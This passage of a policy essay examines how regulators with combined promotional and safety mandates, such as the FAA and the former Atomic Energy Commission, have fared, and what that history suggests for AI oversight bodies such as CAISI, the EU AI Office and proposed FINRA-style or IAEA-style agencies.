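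Congress dealt with part of this problem in section 402 of the 1996 act, which bars the FAA from disclosing safety information that people volunteer if the administrator finds that disclosure would discourage such reports and that withholding the information is consistent with safety. The provision is now section 40123, in the same chapter of the U.S. Code as the list of priorities in *Section 40101*. By 2008, 20 airlines were sharing data from their flight recorders, 73 operators had programs through which employees could report hazards, and airlines were disclosing more than 100 of their own violations a month.

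The three programs do not deserve equal credit. The panel found almost unanimous support for them, but mainly among people who took part in them, and it had no time for a systematic survey. It also found that no FAA office above the local level had routinely analyzed the airlines' disclosures of violations, so these are unlikely to have revealed many national trends. Disclosing violations also let Southwest avoid a penalty in 2007, until the whistleblowers came forward.

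In effect, the 1996 act distanced the FAA from the industry in one section and brought it closer in the next. The panel saw no contradiction because it thought this closeness now served only safety. For that to be true, officials must be willing to reject an improper disclosure from a company they deal with every day. The FAA supervisor responsible for Southwest was not, and the program let him accept and close the airline's report without a second signature. The FAA began requiring a manager's approval in May 2008.

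### The collision over the Potomac

On January 29, 2025, an Army Black Hawk helicopter and an American Airlines regional jet collided half a mile from Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing all 67 people aboard. Michigan Public's *NTSB blames 'deep' systemic failures for deadly midair collision near Washington D.C* (2026) called it the deadliest US aviation disaster in decades. A year later, the NTSB presented 74 findings and 50 recommendations, according to the Eno Center for Transportation's *NTSB Unveils Findings, Probable Cause and Recommendations from DCA Mid-air Collision Investigation* (2026).

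The NTSB's *Midair Collision PSA Airlines Bombardier CRJ700 Airplane and Sikorsky UH-60 Military Helicopter* lists the FAA's failures first in the probable cause. The FAA had placed a helicopter route close to a runway's approach path, had not regularly reviewed the route or the available data, and had not acted on recommendations to reduce the risk of a collision. The air traffic system also relied too much on pilots to see and avoid one another "in order to promote efficient traffic flow." The NTSB also blamed the helicopter crew for failing to keep clear of the jet and the Army for not making sure its pilots understood the errors in their altimeters. The combined workload of two positions had reduced the tower controllers' awareness of the traffic.

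The contributing factors included an "unsustainable airport arrival rate" and airline schedules that regularly strained the tower's staff. This is closer to a conflict between growth and safety than anything in the Southwest affair. But the FAA was acting here as the operator of air traffic control, and moving aircraft efficiently is part of that job whether or not the agency has a legal duty to promote aviation. Congress also contributed to the crowding by authorizing ten more daily takeoffs and landings at the airport in 2024, although the NTSB did not list that decision among the causes.

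As it had after the ValuJet crash, the NTSB cited the FAA's failure to carry out earlier NTSB recommendations, including one for cockpit equipment that receives the positions of nearby aircraft. It also asked the Transportation Department to convene an independent panel on the safety culture of the FAA's air traffic organization. Stimpson's panel had left that organization out of its 2008 review.

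### The promotional duty that Congress kept

The FAA's Office of Commercial Space Transportation still has an explicit promotional duty. It licenses private rocket launches and reentries and must protect the public from them. The law also requires the transportation secretary, who has delegated the task to the FAA, to "encourage, facilitate, and promote" commercial launches. This dual mandate is about as explicit as the one Congress set out to eliminate in 1996.

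The office's record does not show that its promotional duty has made it careless about public safety. No licensed launch killed a bystander in the three decades after licensing began in 1989. In September 2024 the FAA proposed $633,009 in penalties against SpaceX, the largest company it licenses, for alleged violations during two launches.

The FAA's record is weaker on the safety of people aboard commercial spacecraft. In October 2014 the experimental spaceplane SpaceShipTwo broke up over California, killing its copilot. The NTSB found that the FAA's reviews of the permit application were deficient and that pressure to decide within 120 days had interfered with them. The deadline helped the industry in a concrete way, and probably did more harm than the word "promote" could have alone. Since 2004, Congress has also largely barred the FAA from writing rules to protect the occupants of commercial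 spacecraft, so that the industry could develop first.

The comparison with airlines is limited because a good safety record for bystanders is easier to achieve with rockets, which fly from a few sites, usually over water, and carry hardly anyone. Airlines carry millions of people a day.

### Carrigan on regulators with several jobs

Case studies of one agency cannot settle whether combined missions usually do harm. In *Unpacking the Effects of Competing Mandates on Agency Performance* (2018), Christopher Carrigan, a public policy scholar at George Washington University, compared a broad set of US federal agencies and found that those with more programs performed worse. His analysis suggests the main reason was that these agencies more often had to take conflicting stances toward the same people or companies, for example by helping a firm under one program and policing it under another.

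This supports Peña's and Wyden's instinct that the FAA's roles were in tension, but it offers less support for their remedy. If the trouble comes from the different things an agency does to the same companies, changing its statement of purpose but none of its programs leaves most of the trouble in place. One weakness of the comparison across agencies is that Congress may give several programs to agencies whose problems are already hard, and those agencies might do badly under any structure.

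Carrigan's *Structured to Fail?* (2017) challenges the claim that competing missions explain the regulatory failures behind the financial crisis, the 2010 Gulf oil spill and the Fukushima nuclear disaster. The Cato Institute's review of the book, *Structured to Fail*, identifies the three agencies as the Federal Reserve, the US Minerals Management Service and Japan's nuclear safety agency. The Minerals Management Service both collected oil revenue and regulated offshore drilling until the Obama administration split it after the spill. Carrigan has argued that the agency had largely been giving presidents and Congress the additional offshore oil they wanted. On that reading, a separate safety regulator would face the same political pressure.

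An agency can also lose information when it is split. In the debate over whether the Federal Reserve should keep supervising banks, which Carrigan describes at the start of the book, its defenders said direct contact with banks helped it set monetary policy and decide when to lend in a crisis. Critics pointed to the large banks that had failed under its supervision, and both sides could be right. The FAA has the same problem, since the people who run air traffic control learn things that safety regulators need to know. At Reagan National, however, both groups already worked in one agency, and the warnings still did not lead to action.

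## What the case shows about bodies that promote and oversee AI

Writers on AI policy seldom, if ever, cite ValuJet or the FAA's dual mandate. When they bring up the FAA, they mostly discuss how it let Boeing certify much of the 737 MAX. *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020), which proposes private regulators independent of the companies they oversee, treats the FAA's weak supervision of Boeing as a "cautionary tale" about underfunded oversight. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) draws the lesson that companies should not certify their own products, especially under commercial pressure. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) reviewed 43 works that look to nuclear history for lessons about AI, some of which present the FAA, alongside the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), as a possible model for an AI regulator.

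Reason Foundation's *Fixing FAA's air traffic control safety conflict* pairs the FAA's 1996 amendment with an earlier nuclear case, but it is about air traffic control. Writers on AI who discuss dual mandates cite the nuclear case instead of the FAA's.

### The Atomic Energy Commission and its successor

Congress created the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) in 1946 to take over the work of the Manhattan Project, which had built the first atomic bombs. In 1954 Congress opened nuclear power to private companies under the AEC's oversight, so the AEC had to both promote the industry and regulate its safety. The law already limited promotion, calling for peaceful uses of atomic energy "to the maximum extent consistent with" national defense and the public's health and safety.

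That limit did not satisfy the AEC's critics. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, a growing number of them argued during the 1960s that the AEC's rules were too weak on radiation, reactor safety, plant siting and the environment. By 1974 supporters and opponents of nuclear power agreed that the two duties belonged in different agencies. Supporters presumably saw that a regulator suspected of bias could not reassure the public.

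President Ford signed the Energy Reorganization Act on October 11, 1974 (Wellock and Boyle, 2025). The act abolished the Atomic Energy Commission. Its research went to a new agency that later became part of the Department of Energy, and its regulatory work went to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, an independent body under five commissioners (*Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk*, 2016). Congress made a much smaller change to the FAA in 1996, when it changed some wording and left every program in place.

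It is hard to tell whether the split made nuclear power safer. Devanney, who writes in favor of nuclear power, defends the AEC's double role because its plants of the late 1960s produced some of the cheapest electricity ever generated and harmed no member of the public. The NRC was told to focus solely on safety. A regulator in that position is blamed for accidents but gets no credit for cheap power, so it may well demand too much. But a few years without harm to the public is limited evidence of safety, because serious reactor accidents are rare. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979 doesn't settle the question either, because the AEC issued the reactor's construction permit and the NRC issued its operating license.

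The NRC's independence has since come under pressure. In May 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which directed the agency to refocus on encouraging new nuclear power, according to Law360's *NRC Targets Red Tape In Broad Overhaul Of Reactor Regs*. The NRC's chair, Ho Nieh, argued in June 2026 that regulators must license reactors faster because demand for power is soaring. *'Independence does not mean isolation'* (Acharya, 2026) reports that he also defended the agency's autonomy.

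However, in a letter to Nieh dated September 18, 2026, published by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026), lawmakers counted 47 regulations, 27 rulemakings and 71 guidance documents in the overhaul and questioned whether the NRC had studied their combined effect on safety and independent oversight. They worried most about a plan to replace the rule that radiation doses must be "as low as reasonably achievable" with fixed thresholds.

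A president brought a promotional aim back to the regulator without reuniting the two agencies. The separation still had some value because the NRC has to propose such changes in public and lawmakers can demand its reasons.

### Arguments for separate bodies

Some proposals would make a body with no duty to advance AI responsible for AI safety. The campaign group ControlAI wants governments to turn their AI safety institutes, which mostly test models and do research, into independent national regulators. These would set and enforce safety standards for models above certain levels of computing power and general ability. ControlAI argues that countries could then benefit from practical AI while limiting the danger from superintelligence.

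*Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) addresses a harder situation, in which one central project builds artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI roughly as capable as humans in every area. It proposes a safety board that could veto training a large model at a new level of computing power or using a model inside the project for specified kinds of research. Congress would give the board this authority by statute. The paper compares the board to the NRC's five commissioners and contrasts it with the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which, like the NTSB, can only make recommendations. The board would judge technical safety and stay out of decisions about how to use AI against rival states. This limit should make it harder for the project's leaders to override a safety finding by appealing to national advantage, though many real decisions would involve both technical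 safety and national strategy.

Carrigan found that agencies do worse when they must both help and police the same companies. That finding supports this kind of separation, which divides the work itself. Emily de La Bruyère and Nathan Picarsic draw the opposite lesson from nuclear history in *AI Regulatory Lessons from the Atomic Age* (The National Interest, 2025). They praise the 1954 framework as centralized and credit it with letting American companies develop and sell nuclear technology safely, and they want federal AI rules to encourage commercial development in the same way. They do not explain why even the industry's supporters had turned against the AEC's double role by 1974.

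### Belfield's case for a dual mandate

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024), Haydn Belfield, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, proposes an international AI agency that would deliberately have a dual mandate, modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The IAEA's statute requires it to "accelerate and enlarge" the contribution of atomic energy to peace, health and prosperity, and to ensure, as far as it can, that its help does not serve any military purpose. The AI agency would set safety standards for the most advanced models, monitor and inspect the companies and data centers that train them, and spread access to the technology and its benefits.

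Belfield would join these tasks mainly because he expects each to help the other. He argues that common nuclear safeguards won public support for nuclear energy and gave the industry stability. Inspections could likewise assure governments that other countries' training runs are safe, which would make it easier to allow those runs. As part of its promotional task, the agency would train people and build computing infrastructure in countries that lack them, giving those countries something in return for accepting inspections. Belfield would add a stronger incentive by letting only countries that comply with the agency's safeguards import the most advanced chips.

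He answers three common objections to an "IAEA for AI":

- **Governments do not agree on the risks.** Belfield thinks they already agree that advanced AI could threaten national security, and that testing models will supply evidence on the rest.
- **Software is harder to inspect than uranium.** He replies that training the largest models takes huge, visible data centers. By his estimate, one training run in 2030 could use five gigawatts of power and tens of millions of chips. He concedes that the plan loses much of its force if progress stops depending on such computing power.
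- **The IAEA has failed.** He points to assessments that call it remarkably successful, and to its membership of 178 countries, 92 percent of those in the United Nations.

Law and Ho (2023) are more doubtful. Their paper, *Can a dual mandate be a model*, examined the IAEA's double mission for the same purpose. According to Hatz, they stressed that software is hard to monitor and thought it inappropriate to copy any single institution. They also cite research on whether the IAEA's technical help spreads weapons, including a 2014 study by the political scientists Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow. It found that countries receiving help related to the nuclear fuel cycle were more likely to pursue nuclear weapons. Countries that already wanted weapons may have asked for more of that help, so the help did not necessarily cause the pursuit.

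Another difference between the IAEA and the FAA supports Belfield's position. The IAEA promotes civilian nuclear power and checks that nuclear material isn't diverted to weapons, so a government can accept its help and obey its safeguards without giving anything up. The FAA promoted flying and regulated the safety of the same flights, and nearly every safety rule made those flights more expensive. An AI agency would resemble both. It could help a country's hospitals use AI while checking that nobody trains a dangerous model in secret, and the two tasks would hardly conflict. If it also had to decide whether a company may release its newest model, it would face the same conflict as the FAA.

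### Why some writers put capacity first

In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations in July 2026, Vinh Nguyen, Elham Tabassi and Kat Duffy consider the form of a new AI regulator the easy part. They list five unresolved questions that the regulator's success depends on. These are who funds it and whether that funding compromises it; whether it can protect secrets that foreign spies will want; whether allies and the public will trust it; whether it has guaranteed access to models and enough people able to test them; and whether anyone can yet measure what it is supposed to judge. Nguyen was the National Security Agency's chief AI officer and Tabassi was chief AI adviser at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), so both have seen these problems from inside the government.

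Their list omits the wording of the mission. Their view resembles Kettl's argument that the FAA's shortage of capacity mattered more than its conflicting roles. But a regulator's mission can affect its capacity, because a department that exists to promote business may be slow to ask for the money and powers its safety office needs.

### CAISI after its renaming

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is the US government's main office for testing advanced AI models. It is part of NIST, within the Commerce Department, and began under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it and announced that it would "evaluate and enhance" American innovation in commercial AI while keeping the systems secure. He also made it the industry's main point of contact in the government for testing and joint research.

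The phrase "evaluate and enhance" expresses a dual mandate without ranking its two parts. However, it comes from a press statement, which is easier to change than a statute, and Congress has never defined CAISI's duties. The new name and promotional language also seem to have had little effect on the agency's work, much as cautionary language had little effect on the FAA. Two people familiar with CAISI said that it was still testing models and doing research as it had under Biden, according to Transformer's summer 2026 article *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*.

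Decisions by the administration in the spring of 2026 mattered more. In April the White House removed CAISI's new head, Collin Burns, after four days. Transformer attributes this partly to the administration's dislike of Anthropic, the AI company where Burns had been a researcher. In May the Commerce Department took down, without explanation, a web page about CAISI's agreements to test models from xAI, Google and Microsoft. In June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of models.

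The halt to publication is the most serious of these for anyone worried about a dual mandate. The NTSB could show what the FAA had neglected at ValuJet because it had the inspection records and published its findings. If CAISI's assessments stay secret, outsiders cannot tell whether it is lenient toward American companies. There is no public evidence, however, that the administration acted to protect those companies. It may have had other motives, such as keeping the models' capabilities secret.

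One episode fits poorly with the theory that an agency promoting an industry will regulate it leniently. In June 2026 the Commerce Department, whose stated mission is to create the conditions for economic growth, imposed export controls that forced Anthropic to take its Mythos and Fable models offline temporarily. CAISI had apparently tested the technology only days before, and its head, Chris Fall, reportedly received a briefing on what the technology could do, but CAISI's findings seem to have had little influence. Transformer attributes the outcome to a struggle among presidential advisers, the treasury secretary and business leaders. Anthropic thought the restriction was out of proportion to the risk. If Anthropic was right, the problem was CAISI's weakness, which a mission more focused on safety would not have fixed.

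### An evaluator without a license to withhold

The most important difference between CAISI and the FAA is legal power. The FAA certifies aircraft and airlines, can ground them, and can impose penalties. CAISI has none of these powers. It tests models under voluntary agreements, and neither the companies nor other agencies have to act on its findings.

In most of its failures over ValuJet and Southwest, the FAA did not use powers it had. CAISI would instead fail by testing too gently, reporting too little or losing access to the models. Access is its weak point, because a company that dislikes an assessment could decline to submit its next model. That gives CAISI a reason to stay on good terms with the industry even if nobody tells it to promote anything. Its role as the industry's main contact adds to this pressure, much as the FAA's customer service program encouraged inspectors to think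 of airlines as customers. The role also has a benefit, since companies may tell a friendly office about problems they would hide from an enforcer. The FAA's voluntary reporting programs depended on that kind of trust.

Like CAISI, Britain's AI Security Institute lacks direct regulatory powers, but it has almost six times the funding and more than three times the staff. CAISI had about $15 million for the year, of which $5 million was half of a two-year loan. Transformer found that the documents OpenAI and Anthropic published with their new models listed several vulnerabilities discovered by the British institute and none discovered by CAISI. The British institute is also better connected, and its chief technology officer advises the prime minister on AI. The comparison supports the view that capacity matters more than the wording of a mission, although it covers only two institutes, in different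 systems of government.

### The American proposals of 2026

The most modest plan would give CAISI a basis in law. On June 25, 2026, the House Science Committee advanced a bill to do this, Representative Jay Obernolte's AI Security and Innovation Act, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill would raise CAISI's funding to $20 million, the most that House rules allowed, and order a study of whether to move CAISI out of NIST and give it more authority. A legal basis would make CAISI harder to abolish but would not oblige any company to submit a model.

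Obernolte and Representative Lori Trahan had drafted a larger bill, the Great American AI Act, which would authorize $100 million. It would move CAISI out of NIST but keep it in the Commerce Department, where it would license and oversee private auditors of AI models. Companies developing the most advanced models would have to hire a licensed auditor but would not have to follow the auditor's recommendations. The draft would also override state AI laws more broadly than most Democrats would accept, which nearly ended its chances in the current Congress.

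Some lawmakers have discussed moving CAISI to the Department of Energy, War or State because Commerce's mission of economic growth could conflict with safety. This is the closest the American debate has come to the complaint about the FAA. But the other departments have their own missions. The Department of Energy has supercomputing agreements with AI companies, and the Department of War wants to use their models, so a move might replace one conflict of interest with another.

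None of these plans appears to have become law by early December 2026. In September some House Democrats asked the Speaker to delay a recess until Congress passed AI safeguards, according to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action*. Bills still pending when this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

On July 14, 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a different plan, a standards body modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organization that oversees American brokers under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Companies would submit their most advanced models up to 30 days before release for tests of dangerous abilities, at first voluntarily and later as a condition of selling in the United States. Within days, Bloomberg reported that the White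 House was considering a similar plan, in a story Claims Journal reprinted as *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). The industry would pay for the new regulator, which would answer to the SEC. A Chinese account of the report, 杨's *报道：美国考虑设立独立AI监管机构*, adds that the heads of Microsoft, OpenAI and SpaceX had praised Hassabis's idea.

Such a regulator would have no duty to promote AI, but companies would fund it and help write its standards. It would be more independent than the Boeing employees who checked the 737 MAX, because no single company could fire its staff. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy compare this funding to the way credit-rating agencies took payment from the issuers of the securities they rated. Those agencies lost the public's trust in the 2008 financial crisis. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy would let AI companies pay for shared testing equipment but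 keep all industry money away from the people who define "safe."

Frazier (2026), in *Congress Cannot Copy and Paste FINRA into AI*, notes that the Constitution bars Congress from giving a private body coercive power without close government supervision. A body that can keep a model off the market would have a great deal of that power. In a 2024 case, a federal appeals court held that FINRA probably could not expel a member before the SEC had reviewed the decision. But supervision brings the delays that self-regulation is meant to avoid, and Frazier expects the government to take over more of the work over time, as the SEC did with the stock exchanges after 1975. He proposes instead chartering several specialized private evaluators, each answering to an existing agency. CAISI would decide which models they must test and set the minimum standard, but only the government could block a release.

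Officials had circulated a draft executive order to carry out the White House plan for a new body, but the order had stalled by late August, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*. In September, Gadinis (2026) argued in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work* for independent standards and audits instead of any regulator under White House control. The White House body does not appear to have been created by early December.

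### The EU AI Office

The European Union has gone further toward a true dual mandate. The European Commission established its AI Office by a decision of January 24, 2024, and placed it inside the department for digital policy. The decision assigns the Office enforcement tasks, including developing ways to evaluate general-purpose models, monitoring compliance with the EU's AI Act and investigating possible violations. It also assigns the Office to support the faster development and use of trustworthy AI and to contribute to Europe's competitiveness and growth. The decision does not rank these tasks, whereas Congress ranked the FAA's in 1996.

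The AI Act also backs the Office with enforcement powers. The Commission can demand information from developers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models and order a developer to withdraw one. It can fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. The act set August 2, 2026, as the start date for these powers. The Office therefore resembles the FAA of 1996 more closely than CAISI does. When the Office opened, its units for regulation, safety and innovation were separate but all reported to one director.

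The EU AI Office's two duties may collide less often than the FAA's did, because most of the companies it polices are American or Chinese, while those it is supposed to help are European. The risk is that it will be strict with foreign companies and lenient with European ones. If a European developer such as France's Mistral broke the rules, the Office would be in the position the FAA was in with ValuJet, responsible for both the company's growth and its safety.
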